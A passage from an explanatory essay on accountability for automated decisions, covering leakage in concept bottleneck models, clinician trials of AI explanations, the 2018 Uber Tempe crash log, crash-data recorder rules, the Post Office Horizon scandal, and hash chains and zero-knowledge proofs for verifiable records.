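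One way to detect leakage is to work out how accurate the best possible predictor could be if it knew only the true findings. A bottleneck that does better must be using something else (*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025)). Parisini and colleagues measure it for each finding with a score from information theory:

CTL = max(0, [ I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y) ] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis y before anyone knows the finding. I(c, y) is how much of that uncertainty the true finding c removes, and I(ĉ, y) is how much the network's estimate ĉ removes. If the true opacity removes 20% of the uncertainty and the estimate removes 35%, the score is 0.15. A companion score measures how much the estimates reveal about each other.

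Ordinary accuracy tests can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on artificial images of simple shapes, and both predicted every finding and answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the networks' estimates of the findings with the true findings, one network's accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

A low leakage score also does not prove that the stated reason is real. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts, so no extra information had to pass through them.

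### How far leakage can be reduced

Raising λ reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero. The reliable way to prevent it is a "hard" bottleneck, which trains the two stages separately and passes on only a yes or no for each finding. In the pneumonia example, 0.81 and 0.99 would both become "yes", which would remove the hidden signal.

A newer design also appears to avoid leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by scrambling the concepts. A network that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. The paper's own design, which accounts for how concepts occur together, showed no sign of leakage on everyday photographs. A competing network that gets its concepts from an image-and-text model instead of human labels leaked strongly.

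Removing leakage can greatly reduce accuracy when the list of findings is incomplete. In a collection of skin images with 18 labelled findings, a predictor given all the true findings could tell benign from malignant lesions 99.9% of the time. After Parisini and colleagues removed a large part of the list, the best figure was 84%. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) concludes that some leakage is worth having. On bird photographs with only 22 labelled features, a network with an extra channel for unnamed information got 73.3% right, while a leak-free bottleneck got 47.6%. The more accurate network's explanation was incomplete, but he argues that the leak-free network could give only a partial explanation too.

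This trade-off is reasonable for a doctor who can also look at the image, but worse for a patient, who reads "consolidation" in her record and cannot tell whether that finding or the unnamed channel decided her diagnosis.

Espinosa Zarlenga's answer to unreliable corrections is to penalise the network in training for any mistake it makes after every finding has its true value. Doctors seldom check every finding, however. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tried correcting 50 bird features one at a time in random orders. Even with that penalty, 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where predictions were worse on average than with no corrections at all, though usually only slightly. They therefore added a second penalty for each correction that makes matters worse,

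max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it),

and the share fell to 51.4%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 78%.

That improvement may be smaller than it looks. If a network barely responds to corrections, they do little harm but also give little help. In *When Lower Harm Misleads*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately on three collections of breast ultrasound images. A training method meant to limit the worst effects of corrections reduced the harm, but it reduced the help by more in all 21 comparisons. They also tested the penalty from Verghese and colleagues on images of birds. For all 80 sets of features, it lowered harm but raised the loss of the corrected predictions, almost entirely because the predictions were already worse before correction. Corrections also do not consistently help when medical images differ from those used in training,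 according to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025).

### Whether readers catch the errors

All these corrections depend on somebody noticing the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether people notice the mistakes of transparent models in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result.

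People who saw the two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but not significantly better at deciding when to follow it. The model priced a few unusual flats far too high, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the calculation corrected these errors less than those who could not, apparently because the extra detail distracted them. Pointing out the unusual features helped. The participants were not property experts, so a radiologist might do better, but the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that people will notice a model's errors because they can see its calculation.

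In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. They randomly assigned each clinician to see AI predictions either alone or with heat maps. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

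| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study tested post-hoc explanations, so it does not show how clinicians would respond to a bottleneck. A doctor can check an output such as "Consolidation: 90%" against the image, whereas a coloured patch does not name a finding to check. Clinicians may therefore do better with a bottleneck, but the experiment with the flats is a reason to test this before relying on it.

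*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But by the second reading they had already seen every image, and the study did not measure whether they would catch the AI's mistakes.

### Proven accuracy or an explanation

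If explanations do so little to help doctors catch errors, hospitals might do better to choose the most accurate system, even if it gives no reasons. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium works. They rely on such drugs because careful trials have shown that the drugs help. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and a convincing explanation can lead doctors to keep using a treatment that does harm. London concludes that regulators should require evidence that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use, and should not give up accuracy for explanations.

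If 10,000 patients have cancer and a black box detects 95% of the cases while an explainable system detects 92%, choosing the explainable system means missing 300 more cancers.

An accuracy test only reveals errors that lower the score on the test data. In an example that Caruana and others described in 2015, researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model was a readable set of rules, which included a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The rule held in the data because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. It therefore made the model more accurate on past patients, but using it to decide whom to send home would have endangered people with asthma. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the team decided not to use it because it might have learned the same pattern or others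 that nobody could see.

Rafferty and colleagues found a similar fault by reading their own model's weights. One version, which learned freely how diseases produce findings, had a higher AUROC than the ordinary network, but it had also learned a strong link between a collapsed lung and an "unremarkable" X-ray. This link was not visible in the accuracy figures. Their best version used a radiologist's table of plausible links, which prevented it from learning this one.

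London's supporters can rightly argue that a trial of actual admission decisions, and not just of predictions about past patients, would have exposed the asthma model's fault. But some patients might have been harmed before the trial revealed it, while reading the rule took almost no effort. A model proven accurate at one hospital may also be less accurate at another. The lung nodule study cited earlier mentions networks with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of about 0.992 on a standard collection and 0.923 on images from an independent institution. Bottleneck networks may make fewer errors than ordinary ones after some such changes. When Koh and colleagues tested their networks on birds pasted onto unfamiliar backgrounds, the ordinary network got 62.7% wrong and the bottleneck network 48.2%.

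London is right that an explanation cannot replace a trial, and the experiments with clinicians support him on heat maps. His argument is weaker against a bottleneck that is as accurate as the black box, as on the knee X-rays, because choosing it does not reduce accuracy. His argument is strongest where doctors cannot yet name all the findings that matter.

The argument is also about which system a hospital should buy, and knowing that a system is right 95% of the time does not tell a patient whether her own diagnosis is wrong. If the hospital used a hard bottleneck and kept the system's findings along with the doctor's corrections, a second radiologist could look at the X-ray, judge that there was no consolidation, and recalculate the diagnosis without it. A court could also see whether the first doctor had checked that finding or accepted it unchanged.

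## The 2018 Tempe crash: reconstructing a decision from a vehicle's log

A second radiologist can review a diagnosis before treatment begins, but a self-driving car may have only seconds to act, so any review comes afterwards. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

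The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. Because Uber was still developing the system, its log recorded each detection, label, predicted path and planned action. The NTSB used the log to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

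### How the software lost track of her

The car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. As it drove, its software kept repeating three steps:

1. It detected objects and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
2. It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of following that lane. An "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.
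3. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, it changed the car's speed or direction.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software treated the object as new and ignored its earlier positions. Suppose three readings, half a second apart, place a woman 20, 18 and 16 feet from the car's lane. She is moving at 4 feet per second and will reach the lane in 4 seconds. If her label now changes, the software uses only her last position. It can't calculate her speed from a single position, so it has to rely on whatever motion the new label implies.

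The NTSB's timeline shows this happening repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
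| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between standing still and the next lane | No response to her; planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detected an emergency, held back braking for one second |
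| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert, planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator took the wheel, switching the system off |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Operator braked |

At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept the same label for the pedestrian long enough to use some of her tracking history. It still predicted that she would travel along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

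According to the NTSB's fuller analysis, the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not assume they would cross there. If it had consistently labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might have predicted her crossing from her movement. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* reported instead that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB's final report suggests the same.

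### Why the car did not brake hard

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held off braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

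The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of this rule's effect. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second. The distance needed to stop is v² / 2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², this is about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time.

Police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which shortens the distance to 21 metres. Since brakes take a moment to work, the car would probably still have hit her, but at well under 39 mph.

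### What the log added to an explanation of one label

If investigators had only a post-hoc explanation of the label "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds before impact, LIME might have shown them that the software relied on laser reflections from the wheels. That would have seemed reasonable, since Herzberg was pushing a bicycle. It would not have shown that the software had just discarded her earlier positions or that it would later delay braking. The fatal error came from the sequence of labels and the rules that linked them to the car's movement, so explaining any single label would not have revealed it.

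The log also ruled out some plausible explanations. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the system reported no sensor failure, so the car did not simply fail to detect her. The recorded plan shows that when the car slowed slightly before the emergency, it was slowing for the turn, not reacting late to her.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with a September 2018 version, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation is a counterfactual explanation of the whole system, but it is not an independent check, because Uber was testing its own repair on the accident that prompted it.

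The timeline does not explain why the label kept switching. A post-hoc method might have helped with that narrower question.

The investigators also depended on Uber for the data. They could compare the logged speeds with those stored by the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which covered 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. Those modules did not record Uber's labels or predicted paths, so the investigators had no second source for the most important columns of the timeline.

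### What needed other evidence

The driving log showed that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, but not why she took it so late. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators flag unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Video from a camera facing her showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The video did not show what she was looking at. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

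The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety practices. People are bad at watching for failures in a system that rarely fails, and Uber had done too little about this known risk.

Interviews and company documents revealed several decisions that had left the operator as the main safeguard:

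- **A single operator.** In late 2017 Uber stopped putting a second employee in each car.
- **Factory braking switched off.** The Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving, because their radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.
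- **A foreseeable hazard.** Uber trained operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but did not build that possibility into the software. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.
- **Unwatched video.** Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, but rarely checked its recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

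Uber could therefore have discovered the danger from a record it already had. The NTSB also found that Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

### What the law requires a car to record

Ordinary cars store much less data than Uber's test car. Many have an event data recorder, which saves data from a short period around a crash. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the British government, note that these recorders typically save data only if a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags. Hitting a pedestrian may not deploy them. The Volvo's air bags did not deploy when it killed Herzberg, although some of its modules saved data.

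The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires an additional recorder in cars that can drive themselves within a lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It must store an entry when:

- the driver switches the system on, or someone or something switches it off;
- the system asks the driver to take over;
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends;
- the car detects a collision or a severe failure;
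- the system begins a manoeuvre to reduce risk because the driver has not responded.

Each entry must include the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to the nearest second, accurate to within one second. The software version must also be identifiable. The regulation does not require the recorder to store what the system detected, how it labelled an object or where it expected that object to go.

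It would not have applied to Uber's car on that street. If the car had kept only such a record, it would have shown the system starting, the operator overriding it with the steering wheel and, if the car detected it, a collision. An investigator might have concluded, correctly, that a human was driving at the moment of impact, but the operator had been in control for only a fiftieth of a second. The record would have contained nothing about the labels or the delayed braking.

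This partly reflects the recorder's purpose, which the regulation defines as establishing how the system and the driver interacted. UN guidance endorsed by governments in June 2025 goes further, adding continuous data about the car's movement and sensors around events such as collisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. In June 2026, countries also adopted global rules for automated driving that require vehicles to record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

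The recording requirements kept changing until shortly before the vote. In February the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain proposed amendments about "detected objects" (GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026)). An April correction to the draft required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). The drafters then amended the requirements again before adoption, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* (2026).

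Seven seconds of images would have covered the whole period in which Uber's car tracked Herzberg, but they could also have misled investigators, because the car's camera made the road look much darker than it was. She becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when police drove the same car towards the site on another night, the driver could see an officer with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

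### Recorders that keep the reasons

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record a robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. Uber's development log did much of this for one type of car. Winfield and Jirotka's proposal would make such a record standard in robots in use, not only those under development.

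Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a more detailed record called TRACE, which also includes the actions a robot rejected. In each decision cycle, the software records:

1. what the robot detected and which sensor readings support each detection;
2. what it inferred from them, such as whether a person is blocking an aisle;
3. the action it chose, the alternatives, and what would have led it to choose differently;
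4. any difference between the planned and actual movement.

In one example, a warehouse robot stopped because a worker was 1.5 metres away. It recorded that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have continued if its estimate of the collision risk had been below 0.2. The robot produced these counterfactuals when it made the decision, so nobody had to derive them afterwards. TRACE therefore combines a decision trail with a partly self-explaining system, although the part that recognises a worker can still be an opaque neural network.

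Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse. Recording took 0.12 milliseconds per decision, or about 0.1% of the time available to a robot that decided ten times a second. The paper puts the share at about 1%, apparently through an arithmetic error. Storage is a larger burden, at an estimated 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. Keeping six months of records for 100,000 robots would take more than 30 million gigabytes before compression. Temel suggests keeping every record in full for only 24 hours, then summarising routine decisions. If an injury came to light later and nobody had flagged the decision, the details might be gone.

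The paper reports that 98.6% of decisions could be traced to sensor evidence and 98.1% could be reconstructed. The second figure conflicts with the paper's statement that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would give 95.4%. Both results depend heavily on the failure rates Temel chose for the simulation. Temel also estimated the much lower scores for LIME and SHAP without running either method.

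The more serious limitation is that a decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, alternatives and reason, even if the reason is bad. At 2.5 seconds before impact, Uber's car could have stored a complete entry recording that a bicycle was travelling along the next lane and that there was no need to brake. The entry would have accurately recorded the software's reasoning but been wrong about Herzberg, and someone would still have had to compare it with other evidence to discover the mistake. Temel acknowledges that the study did not test whether investigators find the records useful.

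### Who controls the crash data

The NTSB could ask Uber for its log and publish what it found, but federal law bars people from using an NTSB report as evidence when they sue for damages over the accident. Injured people and bereaved families therefore need their own access to the data, which the company they are suing may hold.

A case against Tesla shows how difficult this can be. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026).

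Tesla repeatedly denied having some of the crash data, but a forensic data expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there, according to a news report reproduced in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash case*. The recovered data helped reconstruct the moments before the crash.

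In August 2025 a Miami jury decided that McGee was mostly to blame but that Tesla shared responsibility. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the suggestion it had hidden or lost data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant evidence", Fortune (2025) reported. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

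Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The case was still pending in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting Tesla. Even if the court overturns the verdict, the plaintiffs' difficulty in getting the data will remain relevant to recorder design.

A tamper-evident log would not have solved that problem, because it can reveal a changed entry but a company can still withhold the file. UN Regulation 157 offers a more practical remedy by requiring manufacturers to make the recorder readable through a standard port, provide instructions for access and protect the data against erasure. An expert could then read the data without relying on the manufacturer to search its own files. Who may do so still depends on national law, and the required entries would leave out most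 of what investigators needed in Tempe.

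## The Post Office Horizon system: records that were trusted and wrong

In Tempe, investigators compared the car's logged speeds with those from a second recorder. British courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people based on figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, without making a comparable check.

Horizon is conventional software, not AI. ICL, which Fujitsu later absorbed, built it, and branches began using it in late 1999. Most branches belong to subpostmasters, who run them under contract. If a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, its subpostmaster might have to pay the difference, lose the branch or face prosecution. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act that quashed convictions (Mayer Brown, 2025).

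The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, highlights the harm people suffered, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Fraser (2019), *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court's ruling on a claim by 555 subpostmasters, covers the software in detail.

### How a shortfall arose

Every four or five weeks, a subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and compared the count with Horizon's figures. For cash, the calculation was

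expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out.

Suppose Horizon records that a branch opened with £10,000, received £40,000 and paid out £35,000. The branch should then hold £15,000. If the subpostmaster counts only £14,000, there is a shortfall of £1,000. Someone may have stolen the money or made a mistake at the counter, or Horizon may have recorded £1,000 too much coming in. The subpostmaster cannot tell from the count which of these happened.

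Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as two changes that cancel out. When a branch sells a book of stamps for £8.40, its cash rises by £8.40 and its stock falls by the same amount. Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) explains that this method quickly reveals a mistake on one side of the books. But if the software loses the whole sale or records it twice, the books still balance, and only a count of the till and the stamps will reveal the error.

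Subpostmasters who thought Horizon was wrong could not record this in the system. Its chief architect testified that the designers had deliberately left out a "dispute" button. Subpostmasters could ring a helpline and print their transaction logs on till rolls, but the logs covered only the last 42 days, and later the last 60. Fraser found that subpostmasters could not identify the causes of shortfalls without the Post Office's cooperation.

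### Faults in the software

In 2015 the Post Office publicly denied that there was any evidence of Horizon faults causing losses at the branches featured in a BBC programme. By the end of the 2019 trial, its own expert had accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 faults that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The claimants' expert, whose evidence Fraser preferred, put the number at 21. He and his team had examined about 7,500 of Fujitsu's internal fault records, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert.

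One fault overwrote transactions when an engineer replaced a branch's computer. The new machine was supposed to copy all the old numbered messages before writing any of its own. In one case it copied 660 messages, then wrote a new message 661 a second before it started reading the disk that held the original 661. In another branch, three overwritten messages made the accounts wrong by £3.27.

Another fault involved savings stamps that the Post Office withdrew in 2010. A subpostmaster sent back 137 of them, worth £685, and received a correction for the resulting shortfall. Horizon then put the stamps back into the branch's accounts twice, so the branch appeared to be missing stock worth £1,370. About eight branches had similar problems.

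In August 2017 a subpostmaster tried to order two foreign currencies for one customer, and the network failed between the two orders. When the subpostmaster cancelled the transaction, Horizon cancelled only the Indonesian rupiah. The Singapore dollars stayed in the accounts, creating a shortfall of £204.59 that the Post Office did not correct until November.

The Post Office often corrected such errors with a "transaction correction", and in many years it issued more than 100,000 of these for errors of all kinds. But someone had to trace the error first. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

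The judgment addressed whether Horizon could cause shortfalls but did not decide what had caused any particular subpostmaster's loss. Fraser found a material risk that both versions used between 2000 and 2017 had caused shortfalls. The experts agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

### Changes that subpostmasters could not see

Fujitsu's support staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Some inserted transactions would look as though the subpostmaster had made them. Fujitsu's witnesses accepted this only after Richard Roll, a former employee, described it. The Post Office had made misleading public statements about Fujitsu's powers because Fujitsu had kept their extent secret.

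Nobody can establish how often staff used these powers. For many years the whole support team held the most powerful access role, although Fujitsu had written in its documents that they should not have it. Fujitsu kept no log of such access before 2009. From then until July 2015 it logged when someone signed in and out, but not what they did. The surviving records show 2,175 uses of that role between 2009 and 2019, or roughly one each working day. Many may have been legitimate repairs. Fraser found that remote access had affected the reliability of branch accounts in some instances, but nobody can say how many because records are missing.

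### The better record that nobody consulted

Horizon did keep a more reliable record. Its audit store held every keystroke made at the counter, which people could read but were not supposed to change. In disputes, however, the Post Office usually relied on Credence, a separate system for management reports. An outside review in 2011 found that some users could alter Credence's reports without a documented request or approval.

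In 2012, a customer in Lepton paid a telephone bill of £76.09. According to Credence, the subpostmaster then reversed the payment. He paid the Post Office £76.09 but denied making the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit data, which confirmed that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Nobody would have discovered the error if he had paid without disputing the reversal.

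The Post Office argued that opening the audit store for every correction would be disproportionate. Fujitsu charged for requests above an annual limit, apparently hundreds of pounds each. Fraser accepted that routine corrections did not require the audit data, but saw no sensible reason to ignore it when the Post Office was suspending, dismissing or prosecuting someone.

Some entries in the audit store were also missing or duplicated. Much of the strongest evidence came from Fujitsu's fault records, in which engineers described problems more candidly than the company did in public. Fujitsu disclosed thousands of these records during 2019, including about 5,000 after the trial ended. A court also needs to know about the known faults in the software that produced a decision trail to judge how far it can trust that trail.

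### The presumption that the computer was right

A subpostmaster on trial had to overcome a legal presumption that the computer was working properly. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had made a statement produced by a computer inadmissible unless the party using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to suspect inaccuracy from improper use, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the evidence.

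The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing section 69 in 1997. The Law Gazette reported that the Post Office had supported the change because prosecutions might otherwise fail on technical grounds. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out both rules.

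A defendant needs evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working properly, and in the Horizon cases Fujitsu held most of that evidence. According to *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025), the Law Commission based its reasoning on simple devices such as breath testers. Police can test a breath tester against a known sample of alcohol, but a subpostmaster had no similar way to test a national network that handled about six million transactions a day.

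Restoring section 69 would put the burden back on the prosecution, but that alone might not have protected the subpostmasters. Fujitsu's staff could have testified that the system was working, and a court without the fault records would have had little reason to doubt them. A new rule would also need to require disclosure of known faults and relevant audit data.

Reform would also need limits, because the old wording would now cover every text message and email. The Ministry of Justice proposed limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device only records, such as photographs. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, suggested three levels of scrutiny and moving the burden to the prosecution.

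The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. On 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. She asked what had come of the call for evidence, then withdrew the amendment and urged the government to act at the bill's next stage, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The presumption therefore still applied then. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a government minister, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

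### Detecting a changed entry

Courts would have better reason to trust a tamper-evident log. The linked fingerprints, or hashes, in such a log form a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

H is a function that turns any input into a short code. A toy version adds the previous hash to the amount in the new record, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. For the first record, the previous hash is 0.

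Suppose a branch receives £41, £85 and £203 in cash. The first hash is 37 × (0 + 41) = 1,517, shortened to 517. The second is 37 × (517 + 85) = 22,274, shortened to 274, and the third comes to 649. If someone later changed £85 to £185, Horizon's records would show £100 more than the till held, and the subpostmaster would appear to have lost the money.

| Entry | Cash received | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the change |
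|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £41 | 517 | 517 |
| 2 | £85, changed to £185 | 274 | 974 |
| 3 | £203 | 649 | 549 |

If the editor changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 974, not the stored 274. If the editor also replaces 274 with 974, the third entry no longer matches the second. If the editor recalculates every later hash as well, the whole chain is consistent again.

That is why someone else must hold the latest hash. If the software had printed 649 on the subpostmaster's receipt that evening, she could show that the chain had been altered, because it now ends in 549. A regulator or trade union could also hold the hash. It reveals almost nothing about the transactions and protects every entry before it. Entries made since the last shared hash are unprotected, so the operator has to share a new one often.

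The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could easily find another amount that gives the same code. A modern function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

A hash chain protects the record of a decision but does not show that the operator applied the right rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to show this even if the rule has to stay secret.

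The operator first publishes a commitment to its rule f, which is the hash c = H(f, r), where r is a long random number. Outsiders cannot work out the rule from c, and the operator cannot later substitute a different rule that gives the same c. Without r, an outsider could hash every plausible rule until one matched.

When the operator decides a case with facts x and outcome y, it gives a zero-knowledge proof of the statement "I know an f and an r such that H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y". A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

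In a simple game that illustrates the idea, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours without naming the colours. The friend hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and then asks her whether he did. If the balls were identical, she would guess correctly half the time, so her chance of getting 20 right in a row would be about one in a million. He becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns what they are. A proof about a computer program uses mathematics instead of a game, and it can be a file that anyone can check.

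Kroll and colleagues applied their approach to the American diversity visa lottery, in which the State Department chooses would-be immigrants at random. Publishing the code would not settle whether a draw was honest. If a program takes its random numbers from the momentary state of the computer, nobody can recreate that state afterwards to confirm the winners, as Kroll explained on LSE's blog. A verifiable lottery could instead work as follows:

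1. The department publishes commitments to its program, the list of entrants and a secret random number.
2. Officials roll dice in public, which gives a second number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The program combines both numbers with each entrant's identifier to give every entrant a score, and the lowest scores win.
4. Each entrant receives her score and a proof that it came from the committed program and numbers.

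The department cannot choose its secret number to favour a friend, because it has to commit to it before the dice roll. An entrant can check her own result without seeing anybody else's data. But the proof would not reveal a fictitious person on the original list.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* extends the method from lotteries to court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments and then prove that their actions were consistent with one another. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) adds a public ledger so that no one can backdate a record.

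The main obstacle for machine-learning models is the amount of computing a proof requires. Producing a proof takes far more computing than the calculation it covers, and the work grows with the number of steps. A scorecard needs a few additions, while a large neural network may need billions of multiplications for one result. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the calculation, it would take a second for a scorecard that runs in a millisecond and more than half an hour for a network that runs in two seconds. That delay might be acceptable for a disputed loan but not for every routine application.

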